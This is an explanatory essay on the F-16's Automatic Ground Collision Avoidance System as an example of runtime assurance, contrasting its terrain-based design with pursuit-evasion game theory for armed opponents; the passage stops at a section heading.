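# Runtime assurance against terrain and against armed opponents: what the F-16's ground collision system does and does not show

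## How the F-16 avoids the ground automatically

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software on the F-16 fighter that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls it upright, pulls it into a climb and then returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force has had it on operational F-16s since 2014. It is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, a crash in which a working aircraft flies into the ground, often because the pilot has lost orientation or passed out. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) describes such crashes as the main cause of death in Air Force fighters and attributes a quarter of the fighters destroyed over forty years to them.

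Auto GCAS also interests people who work on autonomous systems because it lets a fairly simple program that engineers have checked thoroughly overrule a pilot, whom nobody can check in that way. The ground is an unusually easy hazard to reason about because, unlike an armed opponent, it doesn't move, hide, deceive or learn. Success against terrain therefore may not show that a similar program could make almost any untrusted controller, such as a neural network, safe in combat as well as in training. How far it is evidence about an armed opponent depends on which features of the ground the design relies on, so we need to understand the design first.

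### The recovery over Arizona in May 2016

On 6 May 2016 (the date given in AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*), a foreign student was practicing air combat over Arizona with his instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan. According to Edwards AFB, the California base whose test squadron had proved the system, both flew with the Arizona Air National Guard's 152nd Fighter Squadron in Tucson, which runs an international F-16 training program. The student entered a turn of more than 8 g, which pressed him into his seat with over eight times his normal weight. Blood drained from his brain and he lost consciousness. A pilot's field of view usually narrows before this happens, but the student said afterwards that he had no such warning.

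The unconscious pilot's turn decayed into a dive from about 17,000 feet with the engine in full afterburner. Aviation Week's *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* included the declassified head-up display recording, and Jalopnik's *Watch An F-16 Save The Life Of Its Unconscious Pilot* reproduces the magazine's timeline. After 22 seconds the nose was almost 50 degrees below the horizon, and O'Sullivan radioed "2 recover!" with the aircraft at 12,320 feet and 587 knots. He called again two seconds later, when it was in a 55-degree dive at 10,800 feet and 613 knots. Just under two seconds after that, at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, he called a third time and Auto GCAS took over. The aircraft bottomed out at 4,370 feet.

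The student regained consciousness during the pull-up and pulled harder, so the end of the recovery was partly his own, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. O'Sullivan could not tell from his own cockpit whether the system or the student had saved the jet. He found out from the recording after the mission, according to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*. It is the system's fourth save in official counts.

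Other accounts give different numbers, mostly because they measure different things. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) write in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The 4,370 feet in the timeline is evidently height above sea level, and the two figures agree if the desert there is at an elevation of about 1,400 feet. Forces News's *Miraculous Escape For Unconscious F-16 Pilot* says the system took over at 2,000 feet, which cannot be right, because the aircraft lost about 4,400 feet between the takeover and its lowest point, even with the student's help. AOPA reports that the student needed perhaps 30 seconds to get the F-16 under control. In the NASA account carried in Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F 16 Pilot*, the 30 seconds passed after he regained control and before he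 thought of his family.

Airman Magazine reported that the student was less than four seconds from death. When the system took over, he was descending at about 1,000 feet per second from some 7,000 feet above the ground. That makes seven seconds to impact, so the magazine's figure is either imprecise or refers to a later moment. Most of those seven seconds were needed for the recovery, because a 5 g pull-up from such a steep, fast dive uses several thousand feet. What matters is the time available, meaning the seconds left before a recovery would only just clear the ground, which runs out well before the aircraft would hit the ground.

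### Runtime assurance

Every earlier safeguard in that dive depended on the student hearing it. A recorded voice called "altitude, altitude" just above 11,000 feet and changed to "pull up" at around 8,000, and the instructor shouted over the radio. Griffin and colleagues report that the Air Force had added several warning systems to the F-16. Pilots missed some of the warnings because they were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious, and extra training did not prevent the crashes either. The remaining option was to take control from the pilot for a few seconds.

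The F-16's system is an example of runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches a controller during operation and overrides it when safety is at risk. The student was the primary controller, the pilot or software that normally commands the aircraft. The monitor was a program that repeatedly calculated whether the jet could still avoid the ground. The backup controller, which is simpler than the primary and which engineers have verified in advance, performed the roll and pull-up. A switch selects which controller's commands reach the aircraft. Engineers call the design a Simplex architecture when the switch hands over completely from primary to backup, as it does here. Gentler versions change the primary controller's command by the smallest amount that keeps the vehicle within its limits.

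In symbols, following Hobbs and colleagues, let x be the state of the aircraft (where it is, how fast it is going, which way it points), u_des the command the primary controller wants, and u_b the command of the backup controller. The command that the aircraft receives is

u_act = u_b if θ(x) is true, and u_act = u_des otherwise.

The key part is the trigger condition, θ, which for Auto GCAS is true when a recovery started now would touch the terrain or a margin around it. This condition does not depend on the pilot's intentions, so the monitor does not have to predict what the pilot will do next or establish whether he is awake. It checks only whether the aircraft can still recover, and takes over when a recovery is about to become impossible.

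This is why the primary controller can go unverified. If a student, a veteran and a neural network each put the jet into the same dive at the same height, the trigger would fire at the same moment. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the safety case gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers do not have to repeat it when that controller changes. This makes the approach attractive for learning software that nobody knows how to verify by the usual methods.

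Someone still has to check the monitor, the switch and the backup controller, because runtime assurance moves the burden of proof to them. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the primary controller, not replace it. They advise against using it where a simple controller would suffice, since the extra parts cost money, can fail, and give cyberattackers more to target.

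The F-16 also departs from the textbook scheme by letting the pilot interrupt a recovery or turn Auto GCAS off altogether. In theory, a fully assured mechanism protects the system for all time, whatever the primary controller does. The pilot is unverified in the technical sense, but the Air Force trusts him a great deal, and his own life is at stake. Anyone who replaced him with an untrusted program would have to think hard about letting it override Auto GCAS in the same way.

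### One computing cycle

Auto GCAS repeats the same calculation throughout a flight. Each calculation starts with a navigation fix, which gives the aircraft's position, velocity and attitude. The software locates this position on an onboard digital elevation map, where it can look up the height of the ground for several miles in any direction.

The system scans only the part of that map where the aircraft could be heading. Griffin and colleagues describe the scanned area as a fan with its narrow end just in front of the nose. Its shape changes with airspeed, turn rate and flight path angle. The fan is symmetrical in straight flight and bends toward the inside of a turn. In a steep dive the scan becomes an octagon, because an aircraft pointing almost straight down might pull out in any direction.

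The software next reduces the scanned terrain to a two-dimensional profile. It divides the scanned area into strips, or bins, that lie across the flight path, and keeps only the highest point in each. If the points in one strip stand at 900, 1,100 and 1,400 feet, the strip counts as 1,400 feet. Checking a flight path against this profile takes far less computing than checking it against the full terrain. The profile can overstate the height of the mapped terrain along the path but never understate it. In a narrow valley, the profile may include the valley wall instead of the floor, and the system may then predict a collision on a route the pilot can see is clear.

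Meanwhile, another routine predicts the recovery maneuver, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up. The roll comes first because pulling while upside down, as the student's aircraft was, would take the aircraft into the ground sooner. The routine repeats the prediction from the current flight condition on every pass, because a supersonic dive needs much more room for recovery than a slow, shallow descent.

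The software then compares the predicted trajectory with the terrain profile. If they touch at any point, with a safety buffer added, it requests a recovery. Hobbs and colleagues call this an implicit method. The alternative would be to compute beforehand every state from which the aircraft can still escape, which the formal theory calls a safe set, and check whether the current state is in it. That set is very hard to compute for a system as complicated as a fighter over real terrain. The implicit method only needs an answer for the aircraft's current state, and simulating one recovery from that state is easy.

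A component called the flight control coupler carries out the request. An F-16's flight controls have an inner loop, which keeps the aircraft stable and moves its control surfaces, and an outer loop, which sends commands to the inner loop. The coupler is part of the outer loop. On F-16s with digital flight controls, it runs in the autopilot software and sends pitch, roll and yaw commands directly to the inner loop. Older F-16s have analog computers with no software to modify, so Griffin and colleagues designed an add-on that sums the coupler's commands with the signals from the pilot's stick and pedals, canceling the pilot's inputs where necessary. Both designs leave the inner loop unchanged, so engineers do not have to prove again that the aircraft flies properly.

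Once a recovery has started, the system holds it until the aircraft is on a course that clears the terrain, which engineers call latching. As the last step, the system immediately ends the recovery and notifies the pilot. Without latching, the trigger condition could stop being met as soon as the nose began to rise, and the system could return control to an unconscious pilot, then start another recovery a moment later.

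Auto GCAS is a backup for only a few seconds. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which handle an emergency and return control as soon as possible, from reversionary controllers, which take over the rest of the job in a simpler way. Auto GCAS is a recovery controller and cannot fly the aircraft home after the pull-up.

### When the system stays off

A recovery based on bad data could be worse than none. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failed inertial navigation system, which senses the aircraft's motion and attitude. If it reported up as down, Auto GCAS would carry out every step correctly and still roll the jet onto its back and pull it into the ground.

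The coupler can move the control surfaces, so it has to run on flight control computers with redundant channels and meet the standards for safety-critical equipment. The navigation, map and trajectory prediction software may run on ordinary avionics without redundancy. A single fault there could produce a false request, and a correctly working coupler would carry it out. Griffin and colleagues therefore put what they call system-wide integrity monitors inside the flight control system to test the health of the other components before any recovery goes ahead.

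Some of these tests are basic, such as checking for a missing "heartbeat", the regular signal that a component is still running, or rejecting values outside a reasonable range. If a supporting component fails, Auto GCAS blocks the recovery and stays inactive until the failure clears. These checks are good at finding missing or absurd data, but false data that look plausible are harder to detect.

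Even without a fault, the system does not act during landing or aerial refueling, at very low speed, or when the wing meets the air at too high an angle. In these conditions the recovery would be dangerous, or the aircraft could not fly it.

### Why preventing collisions comes last

All of these blocks follow from the ranking of Auto GCAS's three top-level requirements, which are, in order, to do no harm, to not interfere, and to prevent collisions. When two of them conflict, the higher one takes priority. According to Griffin and colleagues, the system therefore goes inactive if an attempt to prevent a collision might damage the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission.

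This makes more sense for a collision avoidance system than it first seems to, because an F-16 very rarely needs saving, while the software runs its calculation on every flight. Even a small tendency to act wrongly would therefore have far more opportunities to do damage than the system has to do good. According to Airman Magazine, the Air Force's "do no harm" wording rules out any action that makes the aircraft depart from controlled flight or exceed its own limits or the pilot's.

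"Do not interfere" covers recoveries that are merely unnecessary. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) is a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration of how to bring the system to small civilian aircraft. It distinguishes nuisance activations from harmful ones by what happens if the pilot does nothing. A nuisance activation stays harmless without any response, while a harmful one can grow into a serious hazard unless the pilot steps in.

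Avoiding nuisance matters because a pilot flying fast and low on purpose comes close to the ground all the time, and a system that pulled him up whenever he did so would make the mission impossible. He would also switch it off. Hobbs and colleagues cite a pilot who thought that a single false fly-up would probably be enough for that. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which documents an open-source relative of the F-16 software, adds that repeated false recoveries could distract or disorient a pilot. The ranking therefore sacrifices less protection than it appears to, because meeting the second requirement is a large part of what keeps the system running long enough to meet the third.

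The designers used pilots' judgments to define "too early". In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles and started a recovery when they felt they had to. After each run they rated the timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the maneuver had been. From these data the engineers chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds of time available. If Auto GCAS acts with less time than that available, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the recovery does not count as a nuisance.

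No warning system could work to such a margin, because the pilot needs time to notice the warning, understand it and move the stick. Warnings must therefore come early, and pilots learn to ignore early warnings. An automatic recovery can start later because it doesn't have to allow for the pilot's reaction time. Pilots who want even less interference during low-level flight can select a mode with smaller buffers, which gives less protection.

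Auto GCAS is designed to recover an F-16 if the data are good, the aircraft can fly the maneuver, the pilot has left the system on, and no higher requirement in this ranking prevents it. It does not guarantee that the aircraft will never hit the ground.

### What the design takes from the ground

Within those limits, the design works because the ground is static and mapped, known physics governs the encounter, and one recovery maneuver is enough to avoid it. A particular part of the computing cycle depends on each of these four properties.

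The comparison between trajectory and profile is valid only if the ground is static, because the aircraft will reach the terrain in the profile several seconds after the scan. The software has no routine for predicting where a ridge will be because it does not need one. A ridge also does not respond to the recovery, so an aircraft that climbs away from it has avoided the collision.

The terrain scan relies on a map surveyed long before the flight, so Auto GCAS never has to detect a mountain itself. An early version, built in the 1980s to protect a test aircraft, measured its height with a radar altimeter, which senses only the ground directly below, so it could not detect anything ahead. The map removed that limit, but the aircraft must know its position on the map, and the software cannot account for a tower that nobody recorded.

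Predicting the trajectory is a matter of physics. The terrain is fixed, so the software only has to predict the path of the F-16 itself, and the manufacturer knows how the aircraft rolls and pulls at a given speed. Hobbs and colleagues point out that methods of this type depend on an accurate forecast, and that noise can affect a forecast more as it gets longer. Here the forecast covers a short maneuver by a familiar aircraft, and the system is blocked from acting at low speed or high wing angle, where the aircraft would not follow the predicted maneuver.

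The backup controller relies on a single maneuver, a roll and pull-up, which is enough because up is always away from the ground. Because there is only one maneuver, engineers could verify it beforehand, the computer has to simulate only one trajectory, and the system can wait to act until just before the maneuver would come too late. Pilots also recognize the maneuver from their own training, which helped them trust it.

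This last property depends partly on the aircraft. A fighter has enough thrust to climb out of nearly anything. The FAA VAIL Project notes that slower and less powerful aircraft often cannot, and that their versions of the system choose among at least three maneuvers: a straight climb and a climbing turn to either side. The number of maneuvers also depends on the hazard. The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS), a related system that keeps fighters from hitting each other, evaluates nine.

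The task is also simpler because the ground is always a hazard, which is so obvious that the requirements hardly mention it. Auto GCAS never has to distinguish hostile terrain from friendly terrain or account for deception. Pilots intend to meet the ground only when landing, and the designers handled that case by keeping the system inactive during landings. Other aircraft are harder to handle because they may be wingmen, strangers or enemies, and it is far from clear that any of the four properties holds against an enemy.

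## What the mathematics says about a wall and a pursuer

For a vehicle moving in a straight line toward a wall, a short formula gives the highest speed from which it can still stop in time. The formula changes only slightly if the wall is replaced by an approaching opponent, but no speed satisfies it if the opponent is strong enough. The theory of pursuit games, which dates from the 1950s, extends this problem to vehicles that can turn, conceal their abilities and guess each other's moves.

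### Stopping before a wall

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state in which the vehicle is breaking no safety limit now. The safe set contains only the states from which an available control can keep the vehicle inside the constraint set from then on. Their example is a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car is in the constraint set because it has not yet hit the wall, but it is outside the safe set because it would have to brake at more than 160 times the acceleration of gravity to stop in time.

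For a wall, the safe set is easy to find. Let d be the distance to the wall, v the closing speed and a the hardest braking available. Full braking stops the vehicle after v/a seconds. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it travels v²/2a. This must be no more than d, which gives

v² ≤ 2ad.

With a = 40 m/s² and d = 1,000 m, v can be at most about 283 m/s. An F-16 in a 5 g pull-up slows its descent at roughly 40 m/s², because 1 g of the 5 only offsets its weight. The jet over Arizona was descending at about 305 m/s when Auto GCAS took over, and at that speed the formula gives a stopping distance of about 3,800 feet. The jet lost about 4,400 feet, part of it while it was still rolling upright, so the formula is a fair first approximation.

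During full braking, v² and 2ad shrink at the same rate, so a vehicle that starts to brake when the two are equal stops exactly at the wall. A monitor such as Auto GCAS can therefore wait until just before they are equal to intervene.

### An opponent that accelerates

Now replace the wall with an opponent who can accelerate toward the vehicle at up to b. When the vehicle brakes as hard as it can, the closing speed falls only at a − b, and the condition becomes

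v² ≤ 2(a − b)d.

The table shows what this does to a vehicle with a = 40 m/s².

| Opponent's acceleration b (m/s²) | Highest safe closing speed at 1,000 m | Gap needed at a closing speed of 200 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the wall) | 283 m/s | 500 m |
| 20 | 200 m/s | 1,000 m |
| 30 | 141 m/s | 2,000 m |
| 39 | 45 m/s | 20,000 m |
| 40 | none | no gap is enough |

If the opponent can accelerate as hard as the vehicle (b = a), the vehicle cannot reduce the closing speed, so even a slow approach eventually closes any gap. If the opponent can accelerate harder (b > a), no finite gap is safe forever, even if the two are not closing at the start. With an advantage of 100 m/s², the opponent makes up a lead of 100 kilometers in 45 seconds.

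In practice opponents run out of fuel, battery power or time. Rufus Isaacs, the mathematician who founded the theory of such chases at the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, already had this in mind. The Magnet's *The Homicidal Chauffeur Problem* quotes his 1951 paper, which describes the fleeing player's "only hope being delay until rescue". If the opponent drops out after T seconds, the vehicle is safe provided that the gap exceeds

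vT + ½(b − a)T².

For v = 300 m/s, b − a = 100 m/s² and T = 10 s, this comes to 8,000 m. The initial closing speed accounts for 3,000 m and the opponent's greater acceleration for the other 5,000 m.

This holds only if the opponent stops being dangerous when its endurance ends, for example because it destroys itself. If its motor cuts out instead, it is still closing at 1,300 m/s, and a vehicle that can accelerate away at 40 m/s² would need another 21 kilometers to cancel that speed. Air resistance, which the formula ignores, would slow a real missile.

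The model also has no top speed, so its numbers quickly become extreme. *Pursuit-Evasion Between a Velocity-Constrained Double-Integrator Pursuer and a Single-Integrator Evader* (2025) gives a pursuer of this kind a speed limit for that reason. The model also omits sensing delays and additional attackers. For an aircraft, the biggest omission is that the vehicle can only move along a line, so it can brake or run away but can't turn aside.

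Adding a second dimension can reverse the result. Robertson's *The Homicidal Chauffeur and Other Games* describes a lion and a gladiator who have the same top speed and share a circular arena. The lion would win on a line with a wall at each end, but in the arena the gladiator can escape forever. He moves in straight steps, each at right angles to the diameter he is standing on and away from the lion's half of the arena. These steps can add up to an infinitely long path that never reaches the wall. This works only if both are points, because a lion with any reach would eventually get close enough to catch him.

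### Safe whatever the opponent does

Against a wall, a state is safe if some control works. Against an opponent, it is safe only if some control works whatever the opponent does. Let C be the constraint set and x(t) the state at time t. The two conditions are then:

Wall: there is a control u for which x(t) stays in C at all later times.

Against an opponent, there must be a policy π that keeps x(t) in C at all later times, whatever action w the opponent takes.

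Against an opponent, the vehicle needs a policy, a rule that chooses the control from the current state, instead of a single control, because it may have to respond to what the opponent does. The recovery must also work "for every action" the opponent could take, so simulating a single recovery, as Auto GCAS does, is not enough. One simulation shows only that the recovery works if the opponent behaves as the simulation assumed.

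*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2024) distinguishes robust guarantees, which cover every disturbance within a bound, from probabilistic ones, which allow a small chance of failure under an assumed distribution. It describes probabilistic guarantees as appropriate when the stakes are limited, as with a robot vacuum cleaner that occasionally bumps into something. They could also suit gusts of wind, which occur regardless of where a recovery is weak. But if a recovery fails in 1 percent of possible encounters, an enemy who knows which ones will try to bring them about, so 1 percent is no longer an estimate of how often the recovery will fail.

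### The fast pursuer that cannot turn sharply

Isaacs's games give this stricter kind of answer. *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia, 2020) describes the central task as finding strategies that guarantee each side a certain result regardless of what the other side does. In the best-known of these games, the homicidal chauffeur, a driver tries to run over a pedestrian in an empty parking lot. The car is faster but has a minimum turning radius, while the pedestrian can change direction instantly. A missile chasing a slower, more agile target is in a similar position.

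The pedestrian's best chance is to get beside the car. The driver cannot steer directly into the area around the center of the car's tightest turn on either side, so the driver may do better to drive away first and then come back.

Whether the driver can always win depends on two ratios. Let c be the distance at which the car counts as having caught the pedestrian, divided by its turning radius. Let sin θ be the pedestrian's speed divided by the car's, with θ in radians. According to Robertson, the driver can win from any starting position if

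c > θ sin θ + cos θ − 1.

If c is smaller than the right-hand side, the pedestrian can escape unless he starts too close to the car. For a target half as fast as its pursuer, the right-hand side is about 0.13. A pursuer with a turning radius of 1,000 meters would then need a lethal range of about 130 meters to be sure of a kill. If the target moves at 90 percent of the pursuer's speed, the required range rises to about 440 meters. The one-dimensional model could not produce this escape, because the slower target survives by turning more sharply than its pursuer.

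The attacker can have a guarantee too. *Finite-Time Capture by a Dubins Pursuer Against Unknown Evader Strategies* (Patra, Jha and Hota, 2026) gives a steering rule that uses only the distance to the target and the angle between the pursuer's heading and the line to the target, not the target's current speed or direction. If the target is at most half as fast as the pursuer, the gap shrinks whenever that angle is below 60 degrees, whatever the target does. The rule brings the angle below 60 degrees and keeps it there, and the pursuer catches the target within a time that can be calculated in advance.

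No recovery maneuver can save an aircraft that meets the conditions of this proof, but those conditions are demanding. The formulas require the pursuer's capture radius to be larger than its tightest turning radius, so a missile with a turning radius of one kilometer would have to be deadly at more than a kilometer. They therefore fit an agile robot better than a typical missile.

### Computing the unsafe set

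Few encounters have a formula as short as Robertson's, so for most, a computer has to find the unsafe states numerically. The method in Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin's *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (2005) starts with the collision states and works backward in time. At each step it adds the states from which a pursuer can force a collision whatever the evader does. The result is the backward reachable set. Once it stops growing, the states outside it form the safe set.

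The calculation uses a function g(x) that is zero or negative in a collision and positive otherwise, such as the distance between two aircraft minus the required separation. A second function, φ(x, t), gives the lowest value of g that the pursuer can force between time t and time zero. It equals g at time zero, and at earlier times it satisfies

∂φ/∂t + min[0, H] = 0, where H = max over u of min over w of ∇φ · f(x, u, w).

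Here f describes how the state changes, u is the evader's control and w is the pursuer's. The evader chooses u to maximize φ, and the pursuer chooses w to minimize it. Without the min with zero, an aircraft that flew through another and out the other side before time ran out would count as having avoided it. A state is unsafe if φ is zero or negative there.

The pursuer has more information than the evader. It can respond to the control the evader is using at that moment, though it can't see the evader's future choices. Mitchell and colleagues gave the pursuer this advantage because, when they have to favor one side, they prefer to make the unsafe set too large.

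The method was tested on a game with a known exact solution, played by two identical vehicles with fixed speeds and limited turn rates. The computed boundary of the unsafe set had an average error of less than 3 percent of a grid cell when compared with about 240,000 points on the exact boundary. The error can go in either direction, so the computed boundary is very accurate but not a strict guarantee.

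The paper also reports a trial on about 1,600 examples of real air traffic from the control center for northern California and Nevada. The program treated each aircraft in a pair as if it were trying to come within five nautical miles of the other. It caught every potential conflict and gave three false alarms.

Three is very few for a method that assumes one airliner is pursuing another. The number is probably so low because the researchers took each aircraft's speed and range of turn rates from traffic data, and airliners turn gently. With such modest abilities, assuming the worst intentions still gives a small unsafe set. A fighter or missile can do far more, so the unsafe set around it would be much larger.

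The method's memory use and computing time also grow exponentially with the number of variables. In 2005, problems with up to three variables ran interactively, and those with four or five were slow but feasible. *Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Spacecraft Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses four. Describing a single fighter's position, velocity and attitude takes nine, and including an opponent adds more. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) avoid this growth on a modified F-16 by computing its safe set from one backup maneuver, as Auto GCAS does, but the limits they enforce, such as a minimum altitude, do not maneuver as an opponent would.

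### When the bound is wrong

All of these guarantees depend on a bound on what the opponent can do. Suppose a monitor is designed for b of at most 20 m/s² and allows a closing speed of 200 m/s at 1,000 meters, as the table permits. If the opponent can accelerate at 30 m/s², the vehicle will still be closing at 141 m/s when the gap reaches zero, even if it brakes perfectly. The proof is correct, but it doesn't apply to this opponent because its acceleration exceeds the assumed bound.

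Assuming a higher bound could remedy this, but it would also cause unnecessary interventions. A monitor that allowed for b = 39 would intervene at 45 m/s in the same position. If the opponent's true bound were only 20, most of those interventions would be unnecessary. During air combat, a monitor this cautious would violate the "do not interfere" requirement almost constantly.

An opponent, unlike terrain, can hide its real limit and has reason to. *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game* (Mahapatra, Jha and colleagues, 2025) considers a pedestrian who can choose between two speeds without telling the driver, who has to estimate the pedestrian's top speed from what he has seen. The pedestrian can start slowly, so that the driver steers for a slow target, and speed up later. In numerical examples, this prolongs the chase from some starting positions. The paper also proves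 that from other positions the pedestrian does best to run at full speed throughout.

The driver still wins in the end, but the added time could save a target whose pursuer has limited endurance. In their account of this work, Patra and colleagues note that the driver can't protect himself just by assuming that the pedestrian is almost as fast as the car. An attacker could use the same trick against a runtime monitor that learns its opponent's physical limit by watching, holding back its acceleration until the aircraft had accepted too small a gap. A monitor that uses the opponent's true physical limit is immune to this.

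A bound can also concern how the opponent steers. *Aircraft Missile Avoidance* treats the problem as a game between two vehicles with limited turning and finds that the capture zones depend on the assumptions about each side's decisions. The missile steers as well as possible in one case and follows proportional navigation, a common guidance rule, in another. An aircraft that knows the missile's rule can do at least as well as it could against a perfect missile, but it loses that assurance if the enemy changes the rule with a software update.

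Isaacs recognized early how much such games depend on what each player knows. According to Weintraub and colleagues, he wrote that restricting this information "appears to be the most vital area for future research".

### An escape that the attacker expects

An aircraft inside a true safe set can be predictable without added risk, because its policy works whatever the opponent does, even if the opponent knows the policy. Outside the safe set, no maneuver is certain to work, and survival may depend on what the opponent expects the aircraft to do.

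Suppose an attacker has to commit to an aim point before the aircraft moves. The attacker hits with probability 0.9 after guessing the escape correctly and 0.3 after guessing wrong. If the aircraft always makes the same escape and the attacker knows it, the aircraft survives 10 percent of the time. If it chooses between two equally good escapes by tossing a coin, the attacker is right half the time. The probability of a hit falls to

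0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6,

and the aircraft survives 40 percent of the time. Neither escape has become any better. The whole gain comes from the attacker's uncertainty.

The aircraft has to choose between the two escapes with equal probability. If it chose one 60 percent of the time, the attacker would always aim for that one, and survival would drop to 34 percent. Adding a third escape of the same quality, and choosing evenly among all three, would raise survival to 50 percent. Each further escape would add less, because even an attacker who always guessed wrong would hit 30 percent of the time.

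Isaacs (1955), in *The Problem of Aiming and Evasion*, studied a bomber trying to hit a battleship that is trying to evade it. The bomb takes time to fall, so the bomber has to aim at where the ship will be. He wrote that any fixed plan by the ship becomes "a ruinous policy" once the bomber knows it. He found the full problem too hard and simplified it to a ship that moves one space left or right at each step. If the bomber's information is one step old, the ship should toss a coin to choose each move, and the bomber hits with probability 1/2.

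When the bomber's information is two steps old, the ship could be in any of three places, so ideally the ship would make each equally likely, with probability 1/3. It can do that for one moment, but some of its later moves then become certain, and the bomber can wait for those. The ship's best strategy is to reverse direction with probability 0.382 at each step, which limits the bomber's chance of a hit to 0.382 as well.

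A ship that moves at random must also choose how often to turn. *An Introduction to Evasion Games* (Washburn, 1971) shows that a ship's position is easy to predict if it rarely turns, while a ship that turns constantly hardly gets anywhere because its movements cancel out. In a one-dimensional version, the attacker's weapon covers half of the stretch the ship could reach. If the ship reverses at random moments, it does best with an average of 2.3 reversals while the weapon is on its way, and the attacker then kills it about two-thirds of the time. Against weaker weapons, the ship should turn more often.

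Washburn also points out that the ship could announce an optimal policy without harming its chances. Only the outcome of the next random choice has to stay secret. In principle, then, a randomized policy can still be verified. Engineers could check every maneuver on a list, publish the odds of each and have the aircraft choose one at random at the last moment.

That would still lose the familiarity that helped pilots trust the F-16's recovery. A pilot who might be thrown left, right or upward would have more reason to suspect a malfunction and fight the controls. His wingmen would no longer know which way he would turn or climb. Every additional maneuver also needs testing at every speed and attitude in which the system might use it.

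An aircraft that waits until the last safe moment to pull out of a dive has no safe option left except to pull up. Waiting this long prevents nuisance recoveries, but it also means that an attacker who can see the dive can easily predict the aircraft's next few seconds.

### What drivers assume and an enemy does not grant

Road traffic has a milder version of the problem. Two cars passing in opposite directions on a narrow road may be only a couple of meters apart, and either driver could swerve at a moment that leaves the other no time to respond. If "safe" meant safe whatever the other driver does, neither could use the road. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that were so cautious they could not find a safe moment to merge onto a moderately busy highway and ended up taking the off-ramp.

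Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a well-known way around this. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed it in 2017. It is a set of formal driving rules that lets a car assume that others behave reasonably, and it puts numbers on "reasonably". For a car that follows another, the minimum gap is

v_r ρ + ½αρ² + (v_r + αρ)²/2β − v_f²/2B.

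The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. The rear car needs a response time ρ, during which it might still accelerate at up to α, and then brakes at β or harder. The front car brakes at no more than B. The first three terms give the distance the rear car may need to stop, and the last gives the distance the front car covers before it stops.

If both cars travel at 30 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, α = 3 m/s², β = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the required gap is about 111 meters. If the front car could stop instantly, the last term would be zero and the required gap would be 168 meters. The formula has no term for a front car that reverses at full power toward the one behind, because no reasonable driver does that. Adding one would reintroduce b from the earlier formula.

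Responsibility-Sensitive Safety guarantees that a car will not cause a collision, and within the model there are no collisions if everyone follows the rules. A car can still be hit by one that breaks them, since a car with traffic on all sides can't escape a neighbor who swerves into it. Hsu and colleagues note more generally that any safety guarantee depends on operating conditions, which can include the behavior of nearby agents. On the road, traffic law, insurance and the wish to stay alive help make such conditions realistic.

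An enemy generally lacks these reasons to behave reasonably in this sense, and establishing that the enemy caused a collision does not protect the pilot. Self-preservation may still restrain the pilots of two crewed fighters, because neither wants to ram the other. It doesn't restrain a missile or a cheap drone built to hit something. The laws of war forbid some conduct, but they allow an enemy to feint, hide and accelerate without warning.

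The most plausible replacement is a physical limit. An enemy's missile has only so much fuel and can turn only so tightly, whatever the enemy intends. Such limits are much firmer than an assumption about behavior. The figures for them may be accurate for an old, well-studied weapon, but for a new one they are intelligence estimates, which the enemy will try to distort.

Even a correct limit may not help. Many missiles can accelerate much harder than the aircraft they chase, which puts them in the b > a case, where no gap is safe forever. The defender can use the limit to work out how far away to stay or how long it must survive. If the attacker is already closer than that distance, no backup controller can guarantee survival, however carefully engineers have verified it.

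## Flight tests with terrain and with other aircraft

The Air Force tested Auto GCAS against real terrain for more than 25 years before the system entered service in 2014. This was possible because a mountain has the same shape on every flight and pilots can fly at it repeatedly. Later projects addressed harder cases, in which the aircraft cannot simply climb away or the hazard itself moves.

### From a research aircraft to the fleet

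Auto GCAS began in the mid-1980s as protection for a research F-16 whose pilots were testing an automated attack system. Engineers replaced its radar altimeter with a digital terrain map in 1992, according to Griffin and colleagues.

The Air Force halted the program in the 1990s. Air Combat Command, which runs the service's fighter squadrons, attributed the decision to data on crashes by disoriented pilots. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the case and found that the study he had received "did not have denominators". It presumably counted crashes without the flying hours or sorties needed to calculate rates. He checked the accident reports and obtained the missing figures.

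Flight testing had meanwhile continued with Swedish help. A joint program to fit Auto GCAS to ordinary F-16s and Saab Gripens started in 1997 and flew the system on a fleet F-16 in 1998. The necessary computers and flight control hardware were too expensive for the rest of the fleet. Upgrades between 2000 and 2005 removed that obstacle, and from 2007 to 2010 a new program adapted the 1998 design to the upgraded aircraft. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports more than 2,000 automatic recoveries during the program's 2010 flights. Engineers then adjusted the trajectory predictions and altitude buffers to widen the protection and reduce nuisance activations.

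### Diving at a floor in the air

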